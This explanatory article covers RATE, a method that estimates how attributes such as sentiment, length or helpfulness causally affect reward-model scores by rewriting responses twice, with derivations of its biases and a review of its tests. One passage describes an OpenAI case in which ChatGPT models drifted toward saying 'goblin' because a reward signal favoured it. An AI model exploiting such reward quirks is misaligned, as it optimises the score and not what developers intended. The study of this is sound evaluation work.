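# RATE: measuring what reward models reward by rewriting responses twice

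## Why comparing average rewards misleads

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) is a method for finding out what a reward model rewards. A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these scores to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but often do not know which properties of a response lead to high scores. RATE measures the effect of one property at a time, such as length or sentiment (how positive or negative the response sounds). A language model rewrites each response to change the property, then rewrites the result to change it back. RATE's estimate is the average difference in reward between the two rewritten texts.

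Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) stress in *RATE* that their method measures a causal effect, which a plain comparison of scores does not. They posted a preprint under another title in October 2024 and published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Statisticians also use "RATE" for the rank-weighted average treatment effect, which measures how well a rule picks out the people who gain most from a treatment. That unrelated measure comes from *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021).

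### Reward models and their uses

Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of a next word. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to train one. For each prompt, people or an automated judge compare two responses and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then adjusts the model until its scores predict those choices as well as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

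$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $R(x,y)$ is the reward. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of winning, whether the scores are 5 and 3 or −5 and −7. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback that adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change the probability. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since the two responses in a training pair always share a prompt. The training objective therefore doesn't determine whether a typical answer about tax law should score above or below a typical answer about cats.

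The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rejection sampling is simpler. A developer generates many responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more, in Lambert's guidance) and trains on those with the highest scores. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses when the model is already in use and shows the user the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, and researchers use them in place of human judges to evaluate language models.

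All of these uses select for whatever raises the score, including things nobody meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes one such case. Successive ChatGPT models seemed to use the word "goblin" more and more often, and OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. An audit then pointed to the reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without either word.

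Benchmark scores would probably not have caught this. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model scores one correct response above three incorrect ones. The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six domains. Such scores are useful, but a reward model can pick the correct response for a bad reason. If correct responses also tend to have tidier formatting, a model that rewards formatting will do well.

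### The naive estimator

The obvious way to find out whether a reward model favours some attribute is to collect responses, label each one $W=1$ if it has the attribute and $W=0$ if it does not, and subtract the average reward of the second group from that of the first. This is the naive estimator:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

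where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups.

Suppose a reward model gives film reviews a score of −2 if they have typos and 0 if they don't, regardless of sentiment. Suppose also that 10% of the positive reviews in the dataset have typos, compared with 50% of the negative ones. Positive reviews then average 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and negative reviews average 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0. The naive estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is −0.2 − (−1.0) = +0.8. The true effect is 0, because changing a review from negative to positive without changing its typos would not change its score.

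Statisticians call this confounding. Typos lower the reward, and in this dataset they go together with negative sentiment, so a difference caused by typos shows up as an effect of sentiment. If the two percentages were swapped, the estimate for the same reward model would be −0.8. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. With 10,000 reviews of each kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.82.

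This example is easy to repair. Somebody labels the typos, compares positive with negative reviews among those that have typos (both average −2) and among those that do not (both average 0), and finds no effect. This is rarely possible with real responses, because they differ in vocabulary, formatting, accuracy, tone and many other properties that nobody has labelled, and anyone who tries to hold all of these fixed soon runs out of pairs to compare. If the responses with the attribute mostly answer different prompts from the responses without it, the naive estimate also includes the arbitrary constants that training leaves free to vary between prompts.

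The goblin audit did better on this last point because it compared outputs for the same problem. But an output that mentions a goblin may well be more playful throughout, so a higher score does not by itself show whether the word or the playfulness raised it.

### Potential outcomes and three average effects

To say what the naive estimator misses, it helps to imagine two versions of every response: $Y(1)$, which has the attribute, and $Y(0)$, which lacks it and is otherwise the same. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. One of the two is the response that somebody actually wrote. The other is the counterfactual. The effect of the attribute on that response's reward is

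$$R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)).$$

Both versions answer the same prompt $X$, so any constant peculiar to the prompt cancels. Averaging the difference over different sets of responses gives three quantities:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the population of prompts and responses, and the condition after the bar restricts it to one group. ATE is the average treatment effect over all responses. ATT is the average effect on the treated, meaning the responses that already have the attribute, and ATU is the average effect on the untreated, which lack it. (The vocabulary comes from medical trials.) All three subtract in the same direction, "with" minus "without", so the ATU is not the ATT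 with its sign reversed. The ATE is their weighted average:

$$\text{ATE} = P(W=1)\cdot\text{ATT} + P(W=0)\cdot\text{ATU}$$

The ATT and ATU differ when the attribute affects the reward more for some kinds of response than for others and the two groups contain different mixes of those kinds. For example, people tend to include a worked example in an answer about algebra, where it helps, and leave it out of an answer about a train time. Suppose a worked example adds 3 points on average to the answers that have one (the ATT) and would add only 0.5 to the answers that do not (the ATU). If 40% of answers have one, the ATE is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5.

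The ATT, 3 points, measures how much worked examples add to the reward of the existing answers that have them. The ATU, 0.5 points, measures how much a language model in training could gain by adding worked examples to answers that now lack them. The ATE averages over the whole dataset, so it depends on the share of answers with worked examples. If that share were 80% and the ATT and ATU stayed the same, the ATE would be 2.5 points for the same reward model. An ATE from one dataset therefore may not apply to another.

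With these definitions the error of the naive estimator can be written down exactly. In a large sample it approaches

$$\text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the gap in average reward that would remain between the two groups if every response lacked the attribute. For the film reviews, the ATT is 0. If the positive reviews lost their positive sentiment, they would still average −0.2, because their typos would remain, while the negative reviews would still average −1.0. The bracket is therefore 0.8, the whole naive estimate. In a medical trial, random assignment makes this bracket zero on average, but nobody can randomly assign a sentiment to a review that already exists.

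### Producing the missing version

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so none of the three averages can be computed directly from the data. The same problem is harder in medicine, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A reward model can score both versions of a response, so only the other version is missing, and someone could write it.

For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), researchers paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect changed, such as the food or the service, and everything else stayed the same. The collection came to 15,089 texts, including the edits. Five further labels per text showed that 99% of the edits had made the intended change. The researchers could then measure an aspect's effect on a sentiment classifier by subtracting its output on one version from its output on the other, and check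 other explanation methods against the result. Most of those methods, including the naive estimator (called CONEXP in the paper), did worse than a crude baseline that picks another real review with the right combination of aspects and treats it as the counterfactual.

Hand editing on this scale is slow and expensive, and must be repeated for each new attribute. A language model can do the same job if asked, for example, to make a review negative and change nothing else, but this has only recently become an option. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) tackled the same problem for text classifiers and judged it intractable in most cases to generate a text that differed from the original in only one concept. They changed the classifier's internal representation of the text instead. They trained a second copy of the underlying language model to "forget" the concept while retaining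 related ones, then compared the predictions from the two copies. This avoids rewriting but requires extra training for every concept.

By 2023, language models wrote well enough to generate counterfactual texts directly. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one concept in a review while holding the confounding concepts fixed. They then subtracted the classifier's output on the original from its output on the new text. When the prompt included a few demonstrations, the average error over five classifiers was 0.30, measured against the human edits in CEBaB. The error was 0.52 for the best method that searched for a similar existing review and 0.66 for picking a review at random.

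In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) applied language-model rewriting to reward models to explain single preferences. GPT-4o rewrites the chosen response to be worse, or the rejected one to be better, along each of 15 attributes, and the researchers record which changes flip the reward model's preference. They also compute a flip rate for each attribute over many comparisons. That rate depends partly on how close the two original responses' rewards were, since a small change in reward can flip a narrow preference but not a wide one. RATE instead estimates the average change in reward.

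Gat and colleagues estimate a quantity closer to RATE's, and they prove that methods of this kind rank concepts in the right order of influence. The proof assumes that the classifier's expected output on a generated text equals its expected output under the true intervention. This assumption fails if the language model corrects spelling while changing the sentiment. In the film-review example, the model would turn a negative review full of typos into a positive one without typos. The reward would rise by 2 points, and the comparison with the original would count the rise as an effect of sentiment. RATE adds a second rewrite to correct for such side effects, which Gat and colleagues do not do.

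## The double-rewrite estimator and when it is correct

RATE starts from the same kind of labelled prompts and responses as the naive estimator. The labels can come from human ratings or from a simple rule, such as a cut-off in characters for length. The procedure then has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the response to flip the attribute. For a positive film review, Reber and colleagues tell the model to make the sentiment negative "but change *nothing* else".
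2. The same model receives the rewrite, without the original, and an instruction to flip the attribute back. This produces the rewrite of the rewrite.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten texts as responses to the original prompt.
4. The researcher subtracts the score of the text without the attribute from the score of the text with it, and averages the differences within each group.

Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ stand for the text that the language model returns when asked to give response $y$ the attribute value $w$. The estimates are

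$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATU}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,W_i=0}\Big[R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big)\Big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATT}} + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\widehat{\text{ATU}}$$

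These formulas don't use the original response's reward. The single-rewrite estimator uses it in place of the reward of the twice-rewritten response. It compares $R(x_i,y_i)$ with $R(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,0))$ for responses that have the attribute, and $R(x_i,\text{Re}(y_i,1))$ with $R(x_i,y_i)$ for those that lack it.

Reber and colleagues used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the rewriter. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. The October 2024 preprint also extends the method to an automated judge that reads two responses and picks the better one. The judge compares the two rewritten texts, and its choice replaces the difference in reward.

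### The wording of the instruction

An instruction to make a response "more helpful" doesn't define helpfulness, so what changes depends on the rewriting model. If researchers add that the response should provide further relevant information, that information becomes part of the attribute, and any reward for it counts towards the effect of helpfulness. Two researchers who both report an effect of "helpfulness" may therefore have measured different things. Reber and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, and see an advantage in being able to state the intended change in ordinary language. They write an instruction, read a sample of the rewrites, and reword the instruction until the target attribute changes as intended.

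The label and the instruction can also differ. A label for length might mean "more than 500 characters", while the instruction only asks for a longer text. A rewrite that expands a 100-character answer to 200 characters follows the instruction but stays below the cut-off. RATE's estimate for length therefore measures the effect of the lengthening and shortening that GPT-4o actually does, and the cut-off only sorts the responses into groups.

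### Rewriting there and back

Reading a sample of rewrites is a reasonable way to check whether the sentiment flipped, but it is much worse at catching small changes in grammar, tone or layout. The resulting error in reward is the reward of the rewrite minus the reward of the true counterfactual. Nobody can measure this error directly because the true counterfactual does not exist.

Nikolaos Ignatiadis suggested that Reber and colleagues rewrite the rewrites to check whether anything besides the intended attribute had changed. If the first rewrite changes only the sentiment and the second only changes it back, the final texts should have the same distribution of rewards as the originals. The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, a public set of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic, using a public reward model, ArmoRM. The two distributions visibly differed, so the rewrites had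 changed something other than sentiment.

RATE uses this check to correct the estimate. If GPT-4o tidies every text it rewrites, then the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite are both tidy, so the effect of tidiness on the reward cancels when RATE subtracts one reward from the other.

Two film reviews printed in the paper show the arithmetic. The attribute here is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The researchers had scrambled 30% of the words in the review that does start with a vowel. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, another public reward model, gave these scores:

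| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos ($W=1$) | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos ($W=0$) | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate is the difference between the scores of the two originals, −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. The single-rewrite estimate uses each original and its rewrite, subtracting the "without" score from the "with" score. This gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. GPT-4o had corrected the typos without being asked, and the resulting score change is included in the single-rewrite estimate as a penalty for starting with a vowel. The RATE differences are −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which average to −0.05.

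The second review contains a subtler side effect. It began with "My girlfriend", which GPT-4o changed to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel. The second rewrite changed this to "My ex-girlfriend", which starts with a consonant again but keeps the "ex-". Both texts that RATE compares contain "ex-girlfriend", so any effect of that word on the reward also cancels.

### The theorem and its proof

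To prove that this cancellation works on average, Reber and colleagues write a response as $Y(W,Z,\xi)$. $W$ is the attribute. $Z$ contains the off-target attributes that rewriting never alters, such as topic and language, and $\xi$ contains those it may alter, such as typos. They then make two assumptions.

The first is that rewriting errors are direction-independent. A rewrite flips $W$, keeps $Z$, and replaces $\xi$ with a random draw $\xi'$ from a distribution $P_{\text{Re}}$ that does not depend on $W$:

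$$\text{Re}\big(Y(W,Z,\xi),\,1-W\big) \overset{d}{=} Y(1-W,Z,\xi'), \qquad \xi' \sim P_{\text{Re}}$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". A rewriter that always corrects every typo satisfies this assumption trivially.

The second assumption is additivity. The reward splits into one part that depends on the attribute and the fixed properties, and another that depends on the changeable ones:

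$$R\big(x,Y(W,Z,\xi)\big) = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi)$$

A typo then costs the same number of points in a positive review as in a negative one.

Take a response with the attribute, $y = Y(1,z,v)$, where $z$ and $v$ are its particular values of $Z$ and $\xi$. The first rewrite is $Y(0,z,\xi')$ and the second is $Y(1,z,\xi'')$, with both errors drawn from $P_{\text{Re}}$. The expected difference that RATE records is

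$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,Y(1,z,\xi''))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,Y(0,z,\xi'))\big].$$

By additivity, this equals

$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x,\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x,\xi')].$$

The last two terms cancel because the two errors have the same distribution, which leaves

$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z).$$

Adding and subtracting $R_\xi(x,v)$, the contribution of the original's own typos and formatting, changes nothing:

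$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + R_\xi(x,v)\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + R_\xi(x,v)\big].$$

By additivity again, this is

$$R(x,Y(1,z,v)) - R(x,Y(0,z,v)),$$

the effect of the attribute on the original response. Averaging over all responses with $W=1$ gives the ATT. The same argument with the roles swapped gives the ATU, and the weighted average gives the ATE. If the responses are independent draws from one population that contains both kinds, and the reward is bounded, the estimates also converge at the usual rate: four times as many responses halve the typical error.

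Reber and colleagues describe the two conditions as sufficient, and say that the theorem only shows that the approach is not vacuous. It does not establish how wrong RATE becomes when the conditions fail. The bias formulas below are not in the paper, but they follow from the same algebra with one condition relaxed at a time.

### Errors that depend on the direction

Suppose that rewriting towards $W=1$ leaves an average off-target reward of $e_1$, and rewriting towards $W=0$ leaves $e_0$. A rewriter might, for example, add exclamation marks when it makes a text positive and take them out when it makes one negative. Each difference in RATE subtracts a text rewritten towards 0 from a text rewritten towards 1, whichever came first, so

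$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\text{ATT}}] = \text{ATT} + (e_1 - e_0), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\widehat{\text{ATU}}] = \text{ATU} + (e_1 - e_0),$$

and the ATE is off by $e_1-e_0$ as well. If the exclamation marks are worth 0.3 points, RATE overstates the effect of positive sentiment by 0.3 points, with a hundred reviews or a million.

The there-and-back check can miss this error completely. If positive reviews in the dataset already have exclamation marks and negative ones don't, the second rewrite restores the exclamation marks that the first removed, and the rewards return to their original values. The check detects only changes that remain after both rewrites, and those are mostly the changes that RATE can cancel anyway.

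If exclamation marks count as part of positive sentiment, they belong to $W$ and cause no error. Anything that changes with the direction of the rewrite can be defined into the attribute this way, but "sentiment" then means whatever GPT-4o changes when asked to change sentiment. The estimate is still wrong for someone who wants to know whether a reward model rewards kind words, apart from punctuation.

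Incomplete rewrites cause a different error. If removing the attribute takes away only 80% of its effect on the reward, while adding it works fully, the ATT and ATU estimates are both 20% too small. This may be common, since *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports lower ratings for rewrites that remove a behaviour than for rewrites that add one.

### Drift between the first and second rewrite

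The name "direction-independent" describes only half of the first assumption. The formal version also requires that errors in the second rewrite come from the same distribution as errors in the first, even though the first rewrite starts from text that a person may have written and the second starts from GPT-4o's own prose.

If a rewriter corrects half of the typos on each pass, whichever way it changes the attribute, a review with 40 typos has 20 after the first rewrite and 10 after the second. RATE compares these two rewrites. If each typo lowers the reward by 0.1 points, the second rewrite gains 1 point over the first that has nothing to do with the attribute.

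Call this further change in off-target reward $d$. For responses with the attribute, the second rewrite is the "with" text, so the drift adds to the estimate. For responses without it, the second rewrite is the "without" text, and the drift is subtracted:

$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\text{ATT}}] = \text{ATT} + d, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\widehat{\text{ATU}}] = \text{ATU} - d, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\widehat{\text{ATE}}] = \text{ATE} + \frac{n_1-n_0}{n_1+n_0}\,d.$$

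The error in the ATE vanishes only when the two classes are the same size. If 80% of the responses have the attribute, 60% of the drift remains. The gap between the ATT and the ATU is off by $2d$ even in a balanced dataset. This error matters because Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models, like people, may respond asymmetrically to gaining and losing an attribute, and drift could make a symmetric reward model appear to do so.

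In one sample answer from the paper, the second rewrite changes the length by more than the first. The attribute is length, and the original, which explains why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good, counts as short at about 70 words. GPT-4o expanded it to nearly 120 words and then cut it to 56. ArmoRM gave the original a reward of 0.113, the expanded version 0.127 and the final version 0.138. The single-rewrite estimator gives a gain of 0.013 for the longer text, while RATE gives a loss of 0.011. The final version is also the most tightly written, so it is hard to tell how much of RATE's figure is due to length.

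In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), language models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in succession. The texts settled into a small set of recurring versions, and alternating between prompts or models disrupted this pattern only slightly. This suggests that drift might fade with more passes. But RATE rewrites each text only twice, so the text may not have settled yet, and flipping an attribute is a larger change than paraphrasing.

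A study that uses only half of RATE has no opposite error to offset the drift. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) amplifies a feature such as jargon and then rewrites it away. If the second rewrite also improved the prose, every feature would look less rewarded than it is.

### Rewards that do not add up

Without additivity, the typos and formatting no longer drop out of the answer, even if both rewrites have the same distribution of errors. RATE's expected difference for a response becomes

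$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_{\text{Re}}}\big[R(x,Y(1,z,\xi)) - R(x,Y(0,z,\xi))\big].$$

RATE estimates a causal effect of the attribute, but on text in the rewriter's style. Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 points to the reward of a clean review but only 0.5 to one full of typos, and half of the originals are of each kind. The true ATE is 1.25, but GPT-4o fixes the typos in every review it rewrites, so RATE gives 2.

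How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. If the reward model will train a chatbot, most of the text it scores will be machine-written, so the effect on GPT-4o's prose may be closer to what the developer needs than the effect on forum posts. For a claim about the dataset itself, the effect on GPT-4o's prose is the wrong quantity.

### When one rewrite would do

The single-rewrite estimator costs half as much in rewriting, so it is worth knowing when it fails. Go back to additive rewards and errors that do not depend on direction. Let $g_1$ be the average off-target reward that the first rewrite adds to originals with the attribute, and $g_0$ the amount it adds to originals without it. In the first group the original is the "with" text and misses out on the improvement. In the second group the rewrite is the "with" text and benefits from it:

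$$\text{bias of ATT} = -g_1, \qquad \text{bias of ATU} = +g_0, \qquad \text{bias of ATE} = \frac{n_0\,g_0 - n_1\,g_1}{n_0+n_1}.$$

When the two classes are the same size, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE has bias $(g_0-g_1)/2$, which is zero only when rewriting improves both kinds of original equally. In the two film reviews, $g_1$ is 2.0 and $g_0$ is 0, so the bias is −1.0, which is the entire single-rewrite estimate. When the classes differ in size, even a uniform improvement leaves some bias. The single-rewrite estimates of the ATT and ATU are biased whenever rewriting changes the off-target reward of their group.

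RATE replaces these errors with $+d$ and $-d$. For the ATT and the ATU, the second rewrite therefore makes the error smaller if it changes off-target reward less than the first one did. The rewriter that corrects half of the typos removes 20 in the first pass and 10 in the second, so the single-rewrite estimate of the ATT is 2 points too low and RATE's estimate is 1 point too high.

The shift that Reber and colleagues saw on HH-RLHF cannot be used to tell which case applies there, because a round trip measures only the sum of the two changes. A third rewrite could help separate them. It has the same attribute value as the first rewrite, so under additivity any difference in reward between the first and third rewrites would come from drift alone.

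## Controlled tests and inspection of the rewritten texts

The proof covers an idealised rewriter, so Reber and colleagues also tested RATE with real rewrites. In each of three tests, they created a correlation between the attribute and something else that affects the score, then strengthened the correlation in steps. The attribute's average effect should stay the same, so an estimate that changes with the correlation is wrong.

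### Typos in reviews that start with a vowel

The two film reviews scored earlier come from this test, which uses IMDB reviews. Reber and colleagues scrambled the letters in a share of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel, and repeated the test with larger shares. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored every text as a response to the prompt "Write a movie review:". The expected effect of starting with a vowel on the score is close to zero, however many words are scrambled.

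As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, for the same reasons as in those two reviews. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

GPT-4o corrected the typos in the scrambled review shown earlier, but it doesn't always. In another review, printed in the appendix, it cleaned up the first sentence, which it had to change anyway, and left the rest unchanged, starting with "aMny ealry reviewers". ArmoRM scored the original 0.052 and both rewrites 0.062, so the single-rewrite difference is −0.010. RATE's difference is close to zero because both texts it compares contain the remaining typos.

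### Length and a sentiment classifier

Here the "reward model" is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. Like a reward model, it takes text and returns a number. The attribute is length, which should have little effect on a sentiment score.

Reber and colleagues sorted IMDB reviews into four groups and drew different numbers from each to make eleven datasets. Three of them show the pattern:

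| Positive reviews that are long | Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 |
| 75% | 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 |
| 100% | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 |

These counts come from an appendix table and add up to 9,148 reviews per dataset, but the paper's main text gives 9,374. The table leaves out reviews longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before or after rewriting, which may explain the gap.

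In the last dataset, every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so the naive estimator cannot separate the effects of length and sentiment. Its estimate changed greatly as the correlation grew, while RATE's stayed constant near zero. The single-rewrite estimator did nearly as well here, with estimates near zero that became slightly more negative as the correlation increased.

That slope may arise because GPT-4o exaggerates sentiment when it rewrites, making good reviews sound a little better and bad ones a little worse. A long positive review would then score higher when shortened, and a short negative review would score lower when lengthened. Both changes would make length look harmful. In the balanced dataset, long negative and short positive reviews would produce the opposite errors, which would offset these and hide the problem.

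The expected answer of zero is an assumption, which Reber and colleagues make on the condition that length and sentiment were not strongly correlated in the classifier's training data. They don't name the exact version of DistilBERT, but the scores of one widely used version depend on more than sentiment. Its published description, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports that the model gives "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" a 0.89 probability of being positive for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. The model's training also cut texts off at 128 tokens, and many IMDB reviews are longer. A small true effect of length would therefore not be surprising.

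### Helpfulness and complexity

For the last test, Reber and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. They estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward in versions of the dataset that differed in how often helpful responses were also complex. The first version has 1,287 responses for each combination of helpful or unhelpful and complex or simple, 5,148 in total. In the last version, every complex response is helpful and every simple one is unhelpful.

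Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, so this test can only check whether the estimates stay the same when the mix of responses changes. Reber and colleagues report that, as with length, the naive estimate was highly sensitive to the mix and RATE's was not.

### Errors these tests would miss

The expected answer is zero in both tests that have one, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass them, as would one that halved every effect. Rewrites often fail to flip the attribute, even one as simple as the first letter. Three of the ten randomly chosen vowel examples in the appendix contain a failed flip. Asked to make a review start with a consonant, GPT-4o changed "Up until the last 20 minutes" to "Until the last 20 minutes". Such failures pull the estimate towards zero unless the true effect is already zero, so these two tests can't detect the bias they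 cause.

A correct estimate of the ATE has to be stable here, but a stable estimate can still be wrong by the same amount every time, for example if GPT-4o adds exclamation marks only when it makes a text positive.

The length and helpfulness datasets also contain equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute. Any drift between the first and second rewrites therefore cancels out of the ATE, so these tests would not reveal it. A stable ATE also doesn't show that the other two averages are accurate, because their true values may change with the mix. If extra length raised the classifier's score only for positive reviews, the ATT would rise as more of the long reviews became positive.

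Of the three tests, the typo test is the most convincing evidence against the single-rewrite estimator, but it is an easy case for RATE. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the first letter, and the penalty for a typo should not depend on that letter, so the design nearly guarantees both of the theorem's assumptions. The test shows that the second rewrite removes the kind of error it was meant to remove.

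None of the tests introduces an error that depends on the direction of the rewrite. One could easily do so with an artificial reward that only counts exclamation marks. If "sentiment" means the wording and not the punctuation, its true effect on that reward is zero, so any effect RATE found would be directional error.

Reber and colleagues say that researchers can rerun tests of this kind for a new application, with their own data, attribute and reward model. This is good advice, since the tests need little more than resampling once the rewrites exist. A failure would be a clear warning, but a pass would leave the same errors undetected unless the new tests also included a known nonzero effect. The human edits in CEBaB offer an approximate benchmark of this sort for restaurant reviews.

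### Reading the rewrites

The appendix prints original responses beside both rewrites, with ArmoRM's rewards. Some examples show RATE working well on messy text. An answer from ELI5, a collection of internet forum questions and answers, begins in lower case with "it evolved from the very first first person shooters". GPT-4o was asked only to lengthen it, but also turned it into polished prose. The reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155, so the single-rewrite estimator gives an effect of 0.038 for length. The second rewrite, which shortened the text again, was just as polished and scored 0.147. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it estimates the effect of length at only 0.007.

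Rewriting twice can also cancel larger unintended changes. One response in HH-RLHF asks the user what "task rabbit" means. When told to make the response positive, GPT-4o explained the service instead, and the reward rose by 0.031. The second rewrite kept the explanation, so RATE compares two explanations and records a difference of 0.014.

Other samples have no sensible counterfactual. Rewriting gave some neutral questions an odd tone, as in "annoyingly the same size". A statement about smoking one cigarette a day became one about "enjoying" it, then one about "suffering from" it. It isn't clear what the effect of sentiment would mean for such texts, whichever estimator is used.

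Rewriting a response to change its sentiment can also change its factual claims. One response lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do for a student. In the negative version, GPT-4o wrote "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the claim, and the reward rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as an effect of positive sentiment, even though the negative version contradicts the original response. The there-and-back check would not detect this error, because the reward returns almost exactly to its original value.

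The reward can also return to its original value when the text has changed a good deal. GPT-4o rewrote a lukewarm review of the film *Such a Long Journey* as a negative one, then rewrote that as a rave, in which the original's "jumble of subplots" became a "rich tapestry". ArmoRM gave both the lukewarm original and the rave 0.113. A reward model that responds more strongly to enthusiasm would have scored them differently, and RATE would have measured the effect of GPT-4o's level of enthusiasm, which is higher than the reviewer's.

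Helpfulness causes the most trouble. A rewriter can make a response unhelpful by deleting its content, but the second rewrite starts from what is left. These four responses all began with the label "helpful":

| Original | Rewrite, meant to be unhelpful | Rewrite of the rewrite, meant to be helpful | Single-rewrite difference | RATE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hit songs with chart positions | "Here are some songs from the 2000s." | A friendlier introduction, still without songs | +0.043 | +0.009 |
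| A summary of a conversation about treating anxiety | "There are pills and talking." | A request for more details about the pills | +0.117 | −0.007 |
| An account of clock changes in British Columbia | A shorter, vaguer account | A reply thanking the reader for their thoughts | +0.044 | −0.025 |
| "Horse racing" | A definition of horse racing | A livelier definition | +0.032 | −0.003 |

In the songs example, RATE compares two texts that each introduce a list but don't include it. If the list is part of what makes the response helpful, as most people would say, the single-rewrite figure is probably more accurate. In the anxiety and clock examples, GPT-4o replied to the text as if a user had sent it instead of editing it, so RATE compares an unhelpful response with a chat reply that is no better.

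Seven of the eight responses in the appendix's random sample for helpfulness are labeled "helpful". For those seven, the single-rewrite difference averages 0.038 and the RATE difference averages almost exactly zero. Seven texts are far too few to estimate an effect, but they show how RATE could understate the value of helpfulness. Rewriting loses content mainly in one direction, so the second rewrite does not cancel the loss.

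### Rewriting without the prompt

The "Horse racing" example makes more sense given that GPT-4o never saw the prompts and had only those two words to work from. Human raters called the two-word response helpful, presumably because the user had asked for a topic or a category. A definition would then be a worse response, and ArmoRM, which did see the prompt, scored it lower.

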